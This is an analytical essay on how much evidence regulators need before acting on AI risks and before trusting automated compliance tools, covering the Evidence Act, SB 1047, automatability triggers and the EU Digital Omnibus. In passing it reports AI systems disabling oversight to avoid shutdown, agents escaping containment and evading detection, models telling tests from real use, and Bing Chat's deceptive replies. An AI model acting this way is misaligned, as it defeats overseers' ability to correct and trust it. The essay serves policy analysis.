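# Evidence for AI regulation: what regulators need before relying on automated compliance, and what AI safety research can supply

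## Evidence, regulation and compliance done by technology

Evidence-based policymaking means making and revising rules using systematic evidence about the risks they address and what they achieve once in force. Most of its methods come from medicine, economics and the study of social programmes. In AI regulation, it bears on which risks justify a rule and whether regulators can trust software, including AI systems, to do the work of complying with that rule.

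What counts as evidence depends on the field. In health policy the standard is the randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment group or a comparison group, so that a large difference in outcomes most likely comes from the treatment. Where trials are impossible, health bodies use observational data such as patient records, and they have formal systems for grading how far to trust each set of findings. Nobody can assign interest rates to countries at random, so central banks and finance ministries accept theory, models and forecasts alongside data. AI policy has no settled standard of evidence. Some of its questions suit a trial, such as whether a chatbot helps a novice do something dangerous, while others call for a forecast, such as what models will be able to do in three years.

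### The Evidence Act

The U.S. Congress tried to write the practice into law with the *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, known as the Evidence Act. The president signed it on 14 January 2019, and its first title applies to 24 federal agencies, according to the official page *Evidence Plans*. Each agency must write a learning agenda, which lists the policy questions it wants to answer, the data it intends to collect, the methods it may use and the obstacles it expects, including legal ones. Every year the agency must also issue a plan of the evaluations it will begin, which are systematic studies of whether a programme, policy or organisation is effective and efficient. A senior employee called the evaluation officer oversees the work, and the agency must choose that person for expertise and without regard to party.

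The official definition of evidence is fairly narrow. The *Quick Reference Sheet*, a glossary from the US General Services Administration, defines it as information from statistical activities carried out for a statistical purpose. It also has an entry for "foundational fact-finding", which includes exploratory studies and descriptive statistics. An agency responsible for AI might add to its learning agenda the question of whether developers' safety tests predict harm after release, and then name the incident data needed to answer it.

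All of this concerns planning. The Act's first title sets no minimum amount of evidence that an agency must have before it issues a rule, and how high such a minimum should be is disputed. Agencies have also been slow to do the planning. In *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, Hart, Stefanik and colleagues (2026) checked the 24 agencies in late October 2026 against five criteria, such as having a current learning agenda and having filled three data and evaluation posts. No agency met all five, and only 59 of the 120 results met the standard. Twelve of the 72 posts were vacant. An agency could meet all five criteria and still run poor studies, because the criteria cover documents and appointments.

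Staff numbers have fallen too. Hart (2026), in *The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law*, found that the number of federal employees in 97 occupations relevant to evidence work fell 16.6% between January 2025 and August 2026, from about 565,000 to 471,000, compared with a 12.1% fall across the whole government. Occupation is a rough proxy because it does not show how people spend their time, and the public data do not identify programme evaluators separately. Still, any proposal that relies on a federal agency to test compliance tools has to account for having fewer people who could do the testing.

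### Three ways to write a rule

How much a regulator needs to know also depends on the form of the rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage at which they intervene in a firm's work: planning, action or output.

A technology standard fixes the equipment or method a firm must use. (Coglianese and Lazer call this "technology-based regulation", which differs from technology-based compliance, defined below.) To write a good one, the regulator has to know which method will work for every firm under the rule for as long as the rule stands. That is feasible when firms resemble one another and their technology changes slowly. If a rule required AI developers to remove virology papers from their training data, the regulator could defend it only by showing that the removal takes away the dangerous ability in models of quite different designs, and in next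 year's models too. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives a similar example. A ban on racial variables in AI systems may not prevent discrimination, because a model can still learn to discriminate by using zip codes, which correlate with race.

A performance standard, such as a limit on car exhaust emissions, sets the result and lets the firm choose the method. The regulator no longer has to know the best engine design, but it does have to measure the result, and in the Volkswagen scandal that measurement failed. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2015) recounts that the company's diesel cars apparently emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as the legal limits allowed. Their onboard computers seem to have detected when the car was connected to laboratory test equipment. Regulators took years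 to find out, and did so only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

The remaining option is a management-based rule, which requires the firm to identify its own hazards, plan how to control them, monitor the controls and keep records. American meat inspection shows why a regulator might want this. Inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a routine known as "poke and sniff", which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each meat and poultry processor to work out where contamination could arise, set a limit at each point where the plant could control it, and write down what it would do when a reading exceeded the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

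Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where firms differ widely and results are hard to measure, because firms then know far more than the regulator. The regulator still has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one and find out whether the firm follows its plan. Some laws, however, don't require firms to carry out their plans, including a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less. Planning rules still seem to do some good. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws of this kind, and less foodborne illness after the food-safety rules.

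They argue that AI suits the same approach because models differ in design and use, change quickly, and often produce outputs of concern that are too numerous or ill-defined for an outsider to monitor. They make an exception for narrow tools such as AI-assisted brakes, which can take the same test as any other brakes. The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI statute, largely follows this approach for high-risk systems by requiring continuous risk management, though it also bans some uses outright. Compliance with a management-based rule is hard to automate because most of what the regulator needs is a judgement of whether the risk plan is any good, which is much harder for software to provide than confirmation that the plan exists and has the required headings.

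### Compliance by technology, and a running example

Technology-based compliance means using software or an AI system, instead of human work, to meet a legal duty or prove that one has met it. It is usually called automated compliance when AI systems carry out the tasks largely by themselves. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) uses this term and predicts that future AI systems will take over many core compliance tasks. One common product is the compliance checker, a tool that takes in a description, a document or a model and reports which duties apply or whether the firm meets them.

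O'Keefe and Frazier sketch a law that can serve as a running example. It covers a company that has spent more than $10 million on the computing to train a new AI model and wants to export the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learnt. The company would face a fine if it exported them without authorisation and the model had a listed dangerous ability. A model has this ability if it reliably raises by 50% the chance that a person without advanced training in synthetic biology could engineer a pathogen, or cuts the cost by 50%, compared with a similar person who has the internet but no such model. The figures are placeholders for legislators to change. The law is a performance standard, so applying it depends on measuring how much the model helps such a person.

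The company therefore needs to show that its model lacks the ability. It could hire biologists to examine the model by hand, or run an uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model and others with only the internet. O'Keefe and Frazier note that current methods rely heavily on human experts, which a large firm can afford but a small one may not. Alternatively, the company could use an AI tool that tests the model and reports whether it has the ability.

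Such a tool can flag a harmless model (a false positive) or pass a dangerous one (a false negative). A false positive first harms the company, which may hold back a useful product, while a false negative puts the public at risk. To learn how often each happens, someone has to compare the tool's results with the ground truth, meaning the right answer established independently of the tool. In this example, the ground truth would have to come from trials or expert examinations of many models, some with the ability and some without. Checking that two tools agree is not enough, because both may make the same mistake.

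To interpret a flag, a regulator needs to know both the tool's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of tested models that have the ability. If very few do, most of the models that even a good tool flags may lack it.

Validity, which is separate from error rates, is the degree to which a test measures what the rule is meant to address. Coglianese's article on Volkswagen gives an example from early American airbags. The mandatory test used crash dummies the size of an average adult man, and manufacturers designed airbags that did well on it. Those airbags protected many people, but they also killed children and smaller adults in the front seats in otherwise minor accidents. The test's measurements were accurate, but they didn't show the danger to smaller people. Similarly, a tool might predict perfectly how a model scores on a virology quiz but reveal little about whether a novice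 with that model could make a pathogen.

### Allowing a tool, accepting its output as proof, and making a rule depend on it

A regulator can take three quite different decisions about the company's tool, and debates about automated compliance often run them together.

The smallest step a regulator can take is to allow companies to use the tool. A company may then use it as it might use a consultant, and remains fully liable if the verdict is wrong. The regulator needs little evidence that the tool works, because it can still fine the company and run its own tests. The company has its own reasons to find out whether the tool works. O'Keefe and Frazier advise scepticism about vendors' claims, and here most of that scepticism has to come from the company buying the tool. This arrangement assumes that the regulator has some other way of examining models. If it has none, the tool's verdict becomes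 the only evidence anyone has, and the regulator ends up relying on the tool without having decided to.

Accepting a tool's output as proof of compliance changes who bears the consequences of its mistakes. O'Keefe and Frazier describe protections of varying strength for a company that properly uses an approved tool. The company might face fewer inspections. It might enjoy a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the company complied unless the regulator shows otherwise. At the strongest, using the tool might count as conclusive evidence of reasonable care and so block negligence suits altogether. These are safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who follow a stated practice. With such protection in place, a false negative both lets a dangerous model out and gives the company that released it a defence.

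The regulator therefore needs the tool's error rates, measured against ground truth on models like the ones companies will submit, and reason to think the test is valid. It also needs evidence that the tool still works when a company tries to fool it, since a pass is now worth money. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny protection to firms that mislead or manipulate the tool, but a regulator can enforce that only if it can detect the manipulation, which took years in Volkswagen's case.

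The largest step is to make the rule depend on the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an automatability trigger, a clause that brings a rule into force only once tools can automate compliance accurately and cheaply enough. In their sample text, the pathogen law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that a suitable tool exists, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each. A mistake about the tool would then affect every company and everyone the law is meant to protect. If the Secretary approves a poor tool, the law takes effect on the false premise that a suitable one exists. If no tool qualifies, or nobody can assemble the evidence that one does, the law imposes no duty, however dangerous the models have become. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk, and say that the appeal of triggers depends on whether policymakers worry more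 about regulating too early or too late. The Secretary would need the same accuracy evidence as for a safe harbour, but for the full range of models under the law. The Secretary would also need evidence on the tool's price and on whether every regulated firm can get it.

The ordering is not strict in every case. A trigger that leaves each company liable for its own model may do less harm through any single wrong verdict than a safe harbour that makes the verdict conclusive. The need for evidence depends on how much rests on the tool and how bad an error would be. The US Food and Drug Administration already applies this principle in its framework for AI models that support decisions about drug safety, effectiveness or quality. As DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, summarises it, scrutiny rises with the model's influence, meaning how much its output contributes relative to other evidence,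 and with the consequence of a wrong decision. A pathogen tool that a company uses alongside its own biologists has modest influence. If the tool's verdict settles the legal question by itself, its influence is about as high as it can be. The consequence of an error is severe in both cases.

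## How much evidence regulators should have before they act

Before deciding whether to trust a compliance tool, a regulator has to decide whether it knows enough about the danger to make a rule. In the United States, the debate on that question reached a critical point in September 2024, over a California bill called SB 1047.

### The SB 1047 veto and the call for a high standard

The bill would have required developers of very large AI models to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

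Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also wanted any solution to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but didn't explain what the analysis would contain or how strong its results would have to be. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not asking for proof that harm had already occurred.

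Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced SB 1047, rejected the charge that it lacked an empirical basis, replying in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped write it. That doesn't fully answer the charge, since experts can write a bill with little evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a better point in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, which is that the bill mainly required a company spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of its own choosing. That is close to what Coglianese and Lazer call a management-based rule, and a regulator can defend such a rule without knowing which safeguards are best.

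Five days before the veto of SB 1047, seventeen academics, including Bommasani and Arora, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the best-known statement of the case for waiting. It argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. It defined neither phrase, so it is hard to tell whether the bill would have counted as highly committal. A ban on releasing a class of models plainly would, but a duty to publish a safety plan commits a state to much less. The article itself favoured transparency requirements and suggested a registry of capable models.

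### Marginal risk and if-then protocols

The seventeen wanted researchers to study marginal risk, which is the risk that AI models add to those people already face from existing technology such as search engines. O'Keefe and Frazier's pathogen law applies this idea through its comparison with a person who has only the internet. Without the comparison, a regulator might blame a model for passing on instructions that anyone could find in a library.

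The result depends heavily on the baseline. Some companies measure a new model's marginal risk against existing AI models as well as other technologies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. If each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen by 5% compared with the model before it, each increase looks small, but together they raise the chance by 63%, well over the 50% limit in the pathogen law. Measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, avoids this problem.

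In 2025 the same seventeen, with three more researchers, proposed a fuller programme. They asked for evidence that is credible and helps policymakers choose how to intervene. They acknowledged that health policy has a formal system for grading evidence, while AI policy has only the beginnings of one. They also accepted that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and they wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, with developers and testers disclosing who paid, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to publish bad results. Companies should tell both governments and the public more about their safety practices. Governments should track harm after release and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith, since many companies' terms of service forbid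 the necessary methods. The group also recommended immediately strengthening defences against dangers that exist even without AI, such as those from the sale of biological materials.

They also recommended if-then protocols, which set out in advance how policy will respond if certain evidence appears. Fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use them. They appeal because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does. AI companies have adopted a private version. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a developer commits to adding stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued in 2024 that the law should hold companies to such commitments but let them write the details, because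 too little was known about which abilities to test for. SB 1047 would have taken roughly this approach.

The weak point is the "if". Someone has to detect the ability, and if the test misses it, the safeguards never start. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a danger threshold, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. A protocol that demanded positive proof of danger would have left those models without them. Anyone drafting an if-then law therefore has to decide what happens when the test is inconclusive, and that choice may matter more than the threshold. (An automatability trigger has the same conditional form, but its condition concerns the compliance tools and not the danger.)

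### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave the fullest reply to the 2024 article. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that governments that demand too much of it before they regulate will delay the rules that would produce it.

Existing evidence about AI risks is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, users of Bing Chat, Microsoft's web-browsing assistant, found that it sometimes produced deceptive and threatening replies. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a demographic group and check that the training worked, while subtler biases in the model's associations persist. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle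 Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are also weak evidence of safety. If every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row.

Other biases come from who does the research. AI researchers come from a fairly narrow set of countries and backgrounds, and Casper and colleagues worry that they overlook problems elsewhere, such as those tied to caste in India. They cite a review of 100 influential machine-learning papers that found far more attention to performance than to user rights or ethical principles. Industry also does much of the work itself: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. (Regulators do hear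 from others, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that university, government and civil society commenters supply US agencies with more research citations.)

All this weakens the inference from "nobody has shown much harm" to "there is little harm", but it doesn't show that serious harm is likely. The biases also needn't all favour industry, since a striking laboratory demonstration of a model misbehaving is easy to publicise and may reveal little about ordinary use.

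The argument's historical examples are tobacco and fossil fuels, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Newsom requested the report in the month of the veto. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that called for more studies. The first regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous". Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative.

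Casper and colleagues present three texts side by side and ask readers to guess which is which: a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress criticising SB 1047. The resemblance proves little by itself, because people who are honestly unsure ask for more evidence in much the same words. The older cases were scandalous because companies concealed what they knew, and the California Report states explicitly that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The precedents therefore strongly support compulsory disclosure but give weaker support to restrictions on AI models.

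Casper and colleagues also object that the 2024 article did not disclose the commercial ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and founders of companies that regulation might affect. An update in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not identify them. The group's 2025 work did name its members' positions at companies. Policymakers should know about such ties, but they don't determine whether the argument is right.

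### Rules whose purpose is to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' positive case depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will improve that understanding.

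They use this to defend thresholds like the one in SB 1047. They concede that the amount a company spends on a model is a poor guide to the model's danger, but if the company only has to register the model, a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork. This addresses the worry about covering too many models, but not Newsom's worry that the bill would miss small, dangerous ones, since the paperwork applies only to large developers.

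They then list 15 objectives for evidence-seeking policy, meaning rules whose main purpose is to produce information. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems. Developers of the most advanced systems would register them, document their intended behaviour and basic facts such as their scale, and have the risks assessed both internally and by an independent party. Developers would also report their plans for reducing risk, the system's uses and effects after release, their security measures, their computing resources and whether any shutdown procedure exists. The public would see redacted versions of these documents and the authorities would see full ones, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. The other objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

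Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions as of February 2025:

| Jurisdiction | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Only proposed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Comparison of documents in court was the only objective that no jurisdiction had adopted or proposed. This gap matters because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. A plaintiff's lawyer may find the document later, and Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies to this effect. They propose requiring the documents and exposing them to scrutiny by the public and the courts, so that careless work becomes a liability. But only the EU, China and South Korea had provided for access to the documents, and each only in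 part. Without this scrutiny, a government that collects risk assessments may get many uninformative ones.

They answer two objections. The first is that the 15 objectives would burden developers. They reply that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that large developers have already promised to do many of these things. The second is that the information will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence.

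The second answer is convincing, but the first is less so because some process rules are far more burdensome than others. Filling in a registration form takes an afternoon, while an uplift trial needs volunteers, laboratories and months of work. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) examines this problem for the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. Under EU law, a measure must be suitable and necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Calls for more evidence do not specify how much evaluation a regulator can lawfully require to produce it. A regulator therefore needs some evidence before imposing a burdensome process rule, at least that the risk is plausible and that the required test will reveal something about it.

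By 2025 both camps wanted testing before release, outside assessment, disclosure, incident reporting and protection for people who expose problems. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. Support for such measures extends well beyond the two camps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which researchers around the world agree, includes a call for policymakers to establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". The two camps still disagree mostly about how long substantive rules should wait and how far to rely on a model's cost or computing power in deciding who must comply.

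### Acting before anyone has observed the harm

Regulators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or harmful rule, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Developers also hold much of the relevant information and often keep it private. In its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on.

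The dilemma is harder for some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but for dangers that may come with future capabilities they had to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The evidence can also change within months. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. In September, Bengio reported in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents from leading companies had since escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection. Those events fall short of a permanent loss of control, but a legislature that had begun a two-year inquiry in February would already have been relying on an outdated account.

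The California Report argues that evidence should include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. Prediction is harder for AI, because physicists can calculate an explosion from well-tested theory, while no comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do once millions of people use it. Laboratory tests partly fill this gap. The report cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight in 5% of runs when it was led to believe it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. This result shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in real use.

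The designers of the early internet built it for a small, trusted community. Researchers warned about security in the 1970s, and in 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. By then the insecure design was hard to change. The report's lesson is that early decisions persist, so governments should use early opportunities to build in safety. But a badly designed early rule can persist too, which gives some support to the case for waiting. In the internet, tobacco and climate cases, the people who gave warning turned out to be right, so a fair estimate of how often early warnings deserve action would also have to count the false alarms. These analogies are useful for showing how evidence gets lost or ignored, but they are a poor guide to how likely a particular AI catastrophe is.

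### Two burdens of proof

The dispute so far concerns whether the evidence of a risk is strong enough to justify a rule. When software does the compliance work, a regulator also has to ask whether the evidence about the software is strong enough to accept its results as showing that a company has complied. The reasoning that supports making a rule on thin evidence of a risk also supports requiring stronger evidence about the software.

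Suppose a rule would prevent a catastrophe. Let *H* be the cost of the catastrophe, *p* its probability without the rule, and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. If the catastrophe would cost a thousand times as much as the rule, a probability just above 1 in 1,000 is enough. Now suppose an AI tool replaces human examiners and saves an amount *S*. Let *r* be the probability of catastrophe that the tool adds by passing models the examiners would have stopped. Relying on the tool is worthwhile only if *rH* < *S*, or *r* < *S*/*H*. If *S* equals *C* and the catastrophe again costs a thousand times as much, the regulator needs good grounds for believing that *r* is below 1 in 1,000. As *H* grows, the regulator needs less evidence of danger to justify the rule and more evidence of accuracy to justify the tool. This holds even though real rules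 prevent only part of a harm and nobody knows *H* precisely.

The precautionary principle supports the same conclusion. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes it as shifting the burden of proof to those who promote a technology. Vendors promote AI compliance tools, so a regulator who applies the principle to AI developers has the same reason to apply it to these vendors.

Mistakenly relying on a tool can also be harder to detect than imposing an unnecessary reporting rule. The reports can show that the rule was unnecessary, but if a tool wrongly passes a dangerous model, the company and the regulator may both be reassured and stop looking. Nobody can observe a future catastrophe in order to study it, but regulators can test an existing tool on existing models, although finding the ground truth may be expensive. The evidence so far is a reason for caution. Bengio and colleagues report that performance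 in tests before release does not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier.

A critic can reply that the two burdens are separate only in theory. The pathogen law achieves nothing unless someone can find out which models have the dangerous ability. If an AI tool is the only method that smaller companies can afford, demanding strong evidence for the tool means demanding it for the law too. Opponents of regulation could then concede that the risk is serious and spend years contesting the tool's error rates, which would repeat the tobacco strategy. The critic can add that human methods might not meet the same standard. Bengio and colleagues note doubts about whether red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses, gives reproducible results, and they find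 only limited evidence that current risk management practices work. A regulator who accepts a consultant's opinion but demands proof that software works may simply prefer the more familiar method.

It is fair to compare an automated compliance tool with whatever it would replace, and a regulator with no better method can reasonably let companies use an unproven tool while gathering data on the results. That justifies using the tool, but not treating a pass as proof of compliance. The rule can take effect with only a weak tool available, provided that companies remain liable for their models and outsiders can still examine them. Regulators also have reason to hold approved software to a higher standard than any one consultant. Different consultants tend to miss different things, whereas a single approved tool misses the same things for every company that uses it, and a developer with access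 to the tool can keep adjusting a model until it passes.

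## Proposals to let AI systems do compliance work

Strong evidence about compliance software is expensive to collect, so the software has to offer benefits that justify the expense. Its advocates mainly promise lower compliance costs. The law professor Paul Ohm makes the boldest forecast in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden.

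Ohm argues that most compliance work is fairly simple legal work. Language models can already pass the bar exam, and in randomised experiments law students who used AI tools worked faster and did better on most tasks. He reviews the EU's AI Act and concludes that AI could partly or entirely automate every duty in it. A model can summarise the Act, describe a system's design and training data, write instructions for users and produce training videos for staff. Models can therefore produce the required documents, but the documents will be accurate only if someone supplies or measures the facts in them.

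Ohm replies to sceptics that if AI makes too many mistakes to do compliance work, it would itself need strict regulation. That may be a good argument for regulating AI, but compliance would stay expensive if AI were that unreliable.

O'Keefe and Frazier agree with much of this but expect larger costs to remain, partly because they define compliance costs differently from Ohm. Ohm counts paperwork, due diligence and the judgement they require, but not the changes a rule forces a firm to make. If a law bans facial recognition, for example, Ohm does not count the work police departments must do to dismantle their systems and find other ways to investigate. O'Keefe and Frazier include the cost of redesigning a product to meet a standard.

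### Which tasks AI could take over

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents, which can carry out a growing range of computer tasks, to do much of the work that AI safety rules might require. Agents could red-team another model, run safety evaluations, monitor for incidents and report them, and compile transparency reports. They could also handle much of the cybersecurity protecting a model's weights. They could follow changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, train employees and correspond with regulators.

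Other compliance work is hard to automate. Software can't physically guard a data centre, and some red-teaming depends on people by design. If a rule makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, automation can't shorten the wait. Ohm also includes rules that require people to deal with one another, such as board review or public consultation, and rules so badly drafted that nobody is sure what they require.

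The work that tools cannot do limits how much they can save. If tools can take over a share *a* of compliance costs and save a fraction *s* of that share, total costs fall by *a* × *s*. Tools that take over 60% of costs and save 90% of that share would cut the total by 54%, and even if they were free, they could not cut it by more than 60%. Ohm's forecast requires both *a* and *s* to be close to 1. Neither he nor O'Keefe and Frazier measure them.

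O'Keefe and Frazier also disagree with Ohm about timing. They argue that compliance costs have not yet fallen to zero, and that predicting they will is little help to a legislature deciding whether to regulate now.

### The automatability trigger, clause by clause

In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, present the automatability trigger as a bargain between supporters and opponents of regulation. Supporters would agree to wait, and opponents would commit now to accepting a rule once AI has advanced further. A law with a fixed future start date could achieve something similar, but AI progress is so uncertain that any date may turn out too early or too late.

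The sample trigger for the pathogen law first requires an automated system that can determine whether the law covers a given model. The system needs invoices to check whether the developer spent more than $10 million on computing, because that can't be determined from the model itself. To judge whether the model has the dangerous ability, the system has to predict the result of an uplift trial.

The second clause, which sets the 1% error limits, doesn't specify which models to test the tool on, who should do the testing or how confident the Secretary of Commerce must be in the result. Proving an error rate this low is also difficult in itself. The clause sets the same limit for false positives and false negatives, although a false negative is far worse here. Legislators could easily fix this by setting different limits.

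Under the third clause, the tool must be generally available to all firms the law covers, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation, which is at most 0.1% of what a covered company has spent on computing. The cap applies only to the vendor's price, not to staff time, delays or the cost of retesting after each change to the model. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that it would be hard to measure how much a technology can reduce costs, and harder to predict how much firms would actually save.

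If the tool is generally available, a malicious developer could use its verdicts as a training signal to build a model that is good at engineering pathogens, a danger they raise in a footnote. A more accurate tool would serve this purpose better. Restricting access would reduce the danger, but every firm the law covers would still need to be able to use the tool.

The fourth clause requires an easily interpretable summary of the tool's analysis for further human review. The summary might help a reviewer catch an obvious fault, such as a test that never ran. But someone who sees only the summary is unlikely to notice an ability that the tool missed.

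The Secretary has "reasonable discretion" to judge whether a tool meets all four conditions. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that the text does not require the Secretary to decide, so an administration opposed to regulation could delay the law well beyond what legislators intended. They note that a better draft could require a decision. The sample also has no provision for withdrawing approval, so it is unclear what would happen if the tool failed on the next generation of models or its vendor went out of business.

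O'Keefe and Frazier concede that the law might take effect too late even with a willing Secretary. They think this risk is manageable because AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. That argument fits the pathogen law poorly, because a model might help a novice as soon as it has enough biological knowledge, while validating a compliance tool requires ground truth that people and laboratories have to establish, and their work may not speed up much as AI improves.

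They also argue that a trigger would encourage companies to build compliance tools, because it promises a market for them. But AI developers are among the companies best able to build such a tool, and those the law would cover have an incentive not to, because they benefit as long as no tool qualifies.

### Europe's attempt at a readiness trigger

The nearest real case is the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards showing companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities. The Omnibus therefore proposed that the duties start only after the Commission confirmed that enough support for compliance was available, such as standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. Companies would then have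 six months to prepare if their systems had uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and twelve months if the AI was part of a product already covered by EU safety law.

The original proposal tied the duties to the readiness of standards, though other guidance could also satisfy the condition. It also set deadlines of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, after which the duties would apply even without the standards. O'Keefe and Frazier's sample text has no such deadline. The Commission's condition was otherwise much looser than theirs, since it concerned guidance for companies and set no requirement for the accuracy or price of any tool.

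Businesses disagreed about linking the dates to standards and official guidance. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that SME United, which represents smaller firms, wanted the link. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. One objection to the link was that the Commission could start the countdown early, which left companies with what CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called a "moving target".

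In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, supported fixed dates. Two parliamentary committees did the same a few days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives their reason as "predictability and legal certainty". The final regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that fixed delays replaced the readiness mechanism.

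The final law keeps the Commission's final dates but drops the trigger that would have applied the duties earlier if the standards were ready. Companies can now plan around a fixed date, but the public has lost the chance of earlier protection. The duties will apply on those dates even if the standards are still missing.

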